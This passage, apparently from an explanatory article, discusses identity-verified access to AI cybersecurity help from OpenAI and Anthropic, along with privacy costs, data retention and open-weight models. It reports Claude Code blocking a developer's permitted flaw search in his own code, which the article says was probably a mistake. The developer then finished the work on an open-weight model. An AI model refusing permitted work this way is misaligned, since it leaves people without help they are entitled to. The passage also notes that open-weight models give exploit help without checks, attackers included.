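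Approval does not guarantee lasting access. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after discovering a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described losing access a day after receiving it, though it is unclear from the post whether that fault was the cause. Another user, posting in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, had been approved since April but could not use the required security setting with a work email address. The user opened a personal account, as OpenAI's support staff had suggested, but failed verification there.

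OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Without published approval rates, outsiders can't easily check whether the companies decide fairly.

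Linder and colleagues suggest considering both identity and content, with a more permissive decision tree for people who have passed stricter checks. Unverified users could still receive partial answers instead of refusals. The lowest level of access matters most to pupils, who cannot move up. A provider could reasonably require identification for an automated attack tool while letting anyone study a well-known flaw on a practice site.

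### Privacy and the open-weight alternative

Identity checks require learners to trust two companies. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for an original government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and it does not accept student cards. Persona, an outside verification company, holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal, but says it does not copy them or train models on them. The page gives no retention period.

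The programme also affects the privacy of users' work, because Anthropic requires data retention to monitor approved users for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. This is a reasonable condition for relaxing a filter, since monitoring replaces some of the filter's protection. A student solving a standard exercise gives away little, but a researcher who has found an unpatched flaw is storing a description of it with another company. Cornelißen advises teams to consult their privacy and security staff before accepting this.

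Anthropic is developing a compromise for businesses called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Once the service is generally available, eligible organisations will be able to keep the data in cloud systems they control. The service will not help students with personal subscriptions. At OpenAI, Daybreak approval does not include zero retention, which is a separate arrangement.

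Developers can avoid applying for verification by using an open-weight model. Cornelißen describes a developer who asked Claude Code in November to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that needed only a one-line fix, but its security safeguards then stopped the work and referred him to the verification programme. He finished the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on a hosting service in the European Union. The account does not identify the Claude model, but Anthropic says that all users may look for flaws in their own source code, so the block was probably a mistake.

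The developer rented access to the model, so he did not need a powerful computer of his own. Renting means sending the code to the hosting company, so only someone who runs the model on their own machine keeps the work entirely private. Smaller models make that affordable for simple exercises, though they may explain difficult flaws less well.

For a pupil under 18, an open-weight model may be the only practical way to get help with an exploit when commercial filters block the request. Using one requires no proof of identity, but an attacker can get the same help. A teacher can add some control by running the model on a classroom network that contains only the practice machines.
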